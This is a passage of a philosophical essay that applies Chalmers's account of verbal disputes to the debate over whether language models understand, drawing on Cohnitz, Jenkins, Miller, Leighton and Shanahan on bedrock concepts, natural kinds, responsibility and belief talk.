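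Chalmers expects this reaction whenever someone uses the subscript gambit, and he replies by asking what could depend on the answer. Suppose a foundation offers a million dollars for the first chatbot that understands English. Two judges agree on everything about one entry, but only one wants to pay. The money depends on the answer, but the judges can't find it by studying the chatbot more. They would have to read the foundation's rules or ask its founders what they meant. Chalmers imagines a similar prize for the man and the squirrel, and contrasts it with a dispute over the exact position of one particle. That dispute would normally be pointless too, but it would matter if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the particle, and looking up a word wouldn't settle it.

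One could object that true beliefs are worth having for their own sake, including one about which of the two is understanding. Chalmers answers that someone who knows what "planet" means, and knows everything about Pluto that can be stated without the word, gains almost nothing by adding a belief about whether Pluto is a planet. He thinks it would be fetishistic to value that belief.

He writes that "if we are interested in understanding, it is best to simply move on," which is a little awkward because it uses the disputed word to explain why the leftover question doesn't matter. He could instead say that answering the question wouldn't help anyone predict or explain anything else. This avoids the word but relies on the concept of explanation, which he thinks may itself be bedrock.

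### Is understanding a bedrock concept?

Someone who thinks a question remains after the rephrasing could claim that we have no more basic words for it, as Searle and Chalmers would say about consciousness. A concept may be bedrock if it helps to analyze others but resists analysis itself. Chalmers mentions two more signs, and all three are fallible. People may look for a more basic disagreement beneath the dispute and fail to find one, or a question about the concept may seem to stay open however much they learn in terms that don't use it.

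Most disputes over language models involve a more basic disagreement. LeCun and Brown disagree about what robots will manage to do in a kitchen, and Searle and Chalmers disagree about what produces experience. Once we know this, we know what each pair was arguing about.

The evidence from analysis is mixed. Michael Dummett held that a theory of meaning is a theory of understanding, so at least one major philosopher has used the concept of understanding to explain meaning. Many people have proposed definitions of understanding, and none has satisfied everyone. But Chalmers thinks most ordinary words lack exact definitions, so the lack of a satisfactory one here doesn't show much.

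The best case for treating understanding as bedrock is that "Does the perfect chatbot Z understand?" seems to remain a sensible question even after you learn that Z passes every test and see its weights. No such question would remain about a car. But if a woman speaks Chinese like a native, learned it by dealing with people and things, and has the experience of following every sentence, it would be odd to ask whether she also understands it. So our doubt about Z seems to be mostly about experience, and consciousness was already a candidate for bedrock.

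A defender could reply that the woman's experience is already an experience of what the sentences are about, and that we can't restate this part. That moves the claim from understanding to intentionality in general. The history of the barred words gives the claim some support. When we barred "understand", people could go on arguing about "meaning", then about "refer", then about "about" and "represent". We would expect this if these words belonged to a bedrock family, Chalmers's term for a group of related words that we can't replace all at once, but also if people had half a dozen near-synonyms and no settled rule for applying any of them to machines. Chalmers admits that when a search turns up nothing, we need another way to tell which of these has happened.

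"Understand" wouldn't be bedrock even then, because people could drop it and ask whether a model's states are about anything.

Cohnitz thinks that Chalmers makes it too easy for philosophical disputes to escape the charge of being merely verbal. Philosophers mostly argue about fundamental matters in fundamental terms, so they could claim that almost any of their disputes is bedrock. Cohnitz uses Chalmers's example of a human and a Martian looking at a table with two apples on it. The human counts two objects. The Martian counts three, because Martians regard the pair of apples as another object. They could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects", but the Martian may still insist that the third object really exists, and the human that it doesn't. If each has a different basic concept of existence, and neither can acquire the other's, no new vocabulary will end the dispute,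 yet Cohnitz thinks they are still only talking past each other.

Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. The parties would apply a word to different possible cases even after ideal reflection, and they wouldn't disagree if they applied it to the same cases. Unlike an ordinary verbal dispute, the disagreement continues after they have made every distinction available to them both.

This adds a possible verdict on the dispute over whether the Swamp LLM, which got its random weights by luck, has states that are about anything. If being about something is a bedrock concept that both sides share, Chalmers would call their dispute substantive. If their concepts differ at the most basic level, Cohnitz would say that they have no factual disagreement but can't fix the problem by choosing better words.

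We can't easily tell which of these is true. When two people apply an ordinary phrase such as "go round" to very different cases, that is good evidence that they mean different things by it. But Chalmers denies that this holds for bedrock concepts. Two communities might have the same concept of experience even if one says that only humans are conscious and the other says that flies are. So we can't draw any conclusion from how people sort the cases until we know whether the concept is bedrock, which is what we were trying to find out. Cohnitz likewise says that someone who calls a dispute merely conceptual needs independent evidence.

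### One property behind many abilities

Someone who thinks rephrasing leaves something out may instead compare understanding to gold. People used the word "gold" long before they knew about atoms, and chemists later discovered what gold is. Perhaps "understanding" also names a natural kind, a single property that explains why certain abilities go together. If so, scientists would have to discover what it is, because no list of definitions would settle the question.

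Philosophers have described the abilities in some detail. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills writes that someone who understands why something is true can, among other things, follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* (2014), proposes that such a person knows how one thing depends on another. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), puts more weight on how a whole body of ideas fits together, and she allows those ideas to include useful falsehoods, such as the ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room.

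In people, these abilities usually come together, which is why exams work. But the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly, and the taxi model found short routes but couldn't cope with detours. Whatever links these abilities in people was missing from these models or worked only in some cases.

The gaps are probably smaller in 2026 models. But even if they disappeared, we couldn't conclude that the models had the same property as people, because developers might have trained each ability separately. One could test this by retraining a model to make a particular mistake when it writes haikus, then checking whether its definition of a haiku and its judgments of other people's haikus change too. If they did, that would suggest the abilities have a common source, and if they didn't, the abilities would look more like separate skills.

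The two sides can then have a real disagreement, without using the word "understand", about whether the same kind of mechanism makes the abilities go together in models as in people. If it doesn't, understanding could turn out to be like jade. In the nineteenth century, chemists discovered that people had been using this name for two different minerals, now called jadeite and nephrite. There was no further fact about which of them was really jade, and jewelers still use the word for both.

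Chalmers discusses Hilary Kornblith, who writes about knowledge, and Ruth Millikan, who writes about meaning. Both say they are studying the thing itself rather than our concept of it. Chalmers thinks they would have a stronger case if they said they don't care what knowledge or meaning "really is", only what explains the things we wanted it to explain. Millikan's theory ties meaning to a history of selection, so critics object that a creature formed by accident in a swamp, with no such history, could still speak meaningfully. If she claimed only that selection explains certain facts about language, she could ignore the objection.

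He also expects most philosophical words to have several roles that different properties fill best, except when one role matters far more than the others or one property fills every role best. Understanding in people may be such an exception. The same property may let a student solve new problems, make her explanations worth hearing, and come with the experience of following an argument. In a machine, one property could let it solve new problems and another could make its explanations worth hearing, while nothing came with the experience. Even if we knew all this about the machine, and it was everything we wanted to know, the question "Does it understand?" would have no single answer.

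### Where to stop replacing words

People can dispute the replacement words too. Bubeck and Bender could argue about what makes a problem "unlike" the training data, and LeCun and Brown about which systems learn "mainly" by predicting tokens. If people can bar any word they like, they can bar these as well, and it is hard to see why they should ever stop.

Chalmers thinks that some concepts are more basic than others, and that people should work toward those. Asking whether mice are conscious may help people who disagree about whether mice can see, for example, but it doesn't help much the other way around. Holists deny that there is any such order and think our words form a web in which we can start and stop anywhere. Chalmers has no conclusive argument against this view. He thinks our disputes suggest an order, but he admits that the order might only reflect human psychology, and he treats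 the idea that some concepts are more basic as a promising working hypothesis.

If the holist is right, we should be more careful about saying what a dispute is "really" about. We could say that Searle and Chalmers disagree about both understanding and consciousness, and that their views on the two are connected, but not that consciousness is the more fundamental issue.

The verdict on LeCun and Brown would hardly change. They need a sentence that they interpret the same way but still disagree about, and it needn't consist of basic concepts. "This robot will clear the table tonight without breaking a plate" contains no concepts a philosopher would call basic, but they could watch the robot and agree on the result. Similarly, two mathematicians who disagree about whether a proof is "new" could use Gowers's proposal and ask how long a hint an expert would need to reconstruct it. People can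 stop replacing words once they agree on what would settle the matter. This doesn't help with the dispute over consciousness, where nobody has found a test that both sides accept.

A reviewer suggested to Chalmers that a holist might measure how verbal a dispute is by how little it affects people's other beliefs. Chalmers doubted that this would work. Someone who decides that a chatbot "understands" may also start saying that it "knows", "means" and "grasps" things, while expecting exactly the same behavior from it as before. She now describes the chatbot differently, but her opinion of it may not have changed. By contrast, a dispute over whether the chatbot memorized a certain limerick is about a fact, even though the answer affects almost nothing else she believes.

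### What follows from calling a dispute verbal

Philosophers also disagree about what a verbal dispute is, and some of their disagreements matter for language models. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, proposes that a sincere dispute is merely verbal if the parties don't disagree about its subject matter and only seem to because they use some piece of language differently. According to Cohnitz and Marques (2013), in *Disagreements*, Jenkins denies that such a dispute must end when someone suggests neutral words. The parties may not have suitable words, or they may be too irrational to give up the quarrel. So if two people stop saying "understand" and carry on arguing, that alone doesn't show that they disagree about the models. (Chalmers deals with stubborn people by asking what the parties would agree on if they were reasonable.)

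Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, objects that Jenkins doesn't explain how to identify the subject matter of a dispute. In Miller's example, Aidan and Evan are arguing in a pub about American election results. Aidan says Sanders won "the election" with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan says he won it with 69.8%. Both are right, because Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan means the Hawaiian one. Defining "won" and "vote" wouldn't show them that they mean different elections.

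The term "language model" can cause the same confusion. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that, strictly speaking, the term covers only the part that predicts the next token. But people also use it for ChatGPT, an application built around that part. One person may deny that the predictor understands anything, while another says that a chatbot with a camera and a search tool understands a good deal. They may not disagree at all, and removing "understand" wouldn't reveal this, because they are using "model" differently. Anyone who cites a 2026 chatbot against Bender and Koller's argument about text-only systems may be in the same position as Aidan and Evan.

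Balcerak Jackson (2014) argues in *Verbal Disputes and Substantiveness* that a dispute can be verbal and still leave something to find out. On this account, a dispute is merely verbal when the parties have different ideas about which question they are discussing, and either question may still be substantive. Suppose Ana and Ben argue about whether a real chatbot, rather than Z, understands. Ana is asking how well it will do on new tasks, and Ben is asking whether it has experiences. Learning that their dispute is verbal gives them a reason to stop arguing with each other, but it doesn't answer either question.

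*The verbal dispute about verbal disputes* (2022), a thesis from the University of St Andrews, distinguishes talking past each other from not really disagreeing, and argues that the philosophers who debate what verbal disputes are have been doing both.

### What the word permits

The word "understand" may also matter because of what people do once they have applied it. Chalmers accepts that words can have this kind of power. A philosopher may distinguish several senses of "torture", but it still matters a great deal whether the public counts a particular act as torture. Similarly, people who hear that a system understands medicine may take this as permission to rely on it, credit it or blame it for mistakes.

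We can state each of these permissions without the word:

| Permission or duty | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| A pharmacist may fill a prescription that only the model has checked. | How often the model misses dangerous errors, compared with pharmacists |
| A journal may name the model as the source of a proof. | Which steps came from the model, and what journals want credit to do |
| The hospital must pay when the model's advice harms a patient. | Who chose to use the model, what they knew about its faults, and what the law should require |
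| Users ought not to insult the model for fun. | Whether it has experiences, and whether the habit makes people worse |

The questions in the table don't all need the same answer. We rely on calculators without giving them credit, and we hold a new doctor responsible for mistakes before we trust her to work alone. People who try to settle every question by deciding whether the model "understands" will probably get some of the answers wrong.

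Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, separates reliance from responsibility in much this way. In one example, a user asks what Paris is known for, then explains that he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologizes and mentions a replica of the Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat on it. Leighton calls a system that adjusts in this way norm-sensitive. A norm-responsible agent also recognizes its claims as its own commitments and can be held to them. Leighton thinks models are only norm-sensitive, so the people who build, deploy and use them are responsible for their errors, and a human should verify their output when the stakes are high.

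Part of this claim is easy to test. Leighton says that a model may conclude in one conversation that an action is right and in another that it is wrong, without feeling any pressure to reconcile the two. Developers could try to build a system that keeps track of its conclusions and either defends or withdraws them. But Leighton also says that finding an old statement in a memory file isn't the same as owning it, and that models lack a self-conscious relation to what they say. Without the words "responsible" and "own", what remains is a prediction about consistency and a claim about self-consciousness, and a system could be consistent without settling whether it has that self-conscious relation.

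Leighton also says that most parties to the debate agree about what the models do, and disagree because their theories of meaning have different requirements. Followers of Paul Grice require a speaker who intends the listener to recognize her intention, while others require a causal link to the world or an evolved function. Unusually, Leighton neither chooses a theory nor dismisses the argument as merely verbal, but suggests starting from what all the theories accept and adding a theory's further requirements only if they help with the purpose at hand. On this approach, we would ask in what sense, and for which purposes, a model takes part in language.

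This is close to Chalmers's advice about roles, but Leighton thinks people still disagree substantively about when they are entitled to treat a sentence as being about the world. We can test this by asking what a follower of Grice would forbid. If a chatbot says that the train leaves at three, he would let a traveler rely on it just as she relies on the station clock, which doesn't intend anything either. He denies only that the chatbot told her something. If he and Leighton also agree about who should compensate her when she misses the train, they are arguing about the word "told"; otherwise, they have a real dispute about responsibility. So Leighton is right not to call the whole debate verbal, but parts of it are.

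After people have settled all the permissions, they still have to decide which words to use. Chalmers counts this as a substantive question too, and borrows the philosopher Charles Peirce's phrase for it, "the ethics of terminology". If everyone were perfectly rational, it wouldn't matter which word went with which idea. But a word's associations influence real people, so some ways of using it can be better than others. His test excludes such questions because they aren't about the models, but some people in the debate may care about them most.

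Shanahan is one of them. He wrote in an earlier paper that a bare language model "does not really know anything", and some readers took him to mean that models are just next-token predictors and can't have beliefs. He explains that he was talking about words. When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" isn't always the appropriate word for what a model says, even if it would be for a person who said the same thing. He follows the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein and dislikes metaphysical claims about what something "is". He takes the same approach to consciousness, though he calls it a far trickier case.

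Shanahan thinks the word "belief" applies most naturally when someone finds something out and changes what she does. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a chatbot that only exchanges text can't. He thinks that as developers add cameras, web searches and robot bodies, we need fewer caveats when we talk about what a system believes.

If they avoid the word "belief", Shanahan and someone who uses it freely can agree about everything that happens with the pot. Shanahan himself finds it natural to say in conversation that ChatGPT "thinks" something, but the two may still disagree about whether talking this way misleads people. Researchers could test this by describing the same assistant to two groups of users, telling one what it "believes" and the other what it "outputs", and counting how often each group checks its answers. If the first group checked as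 often as the second, Shanahan would have less reason to urge caution.
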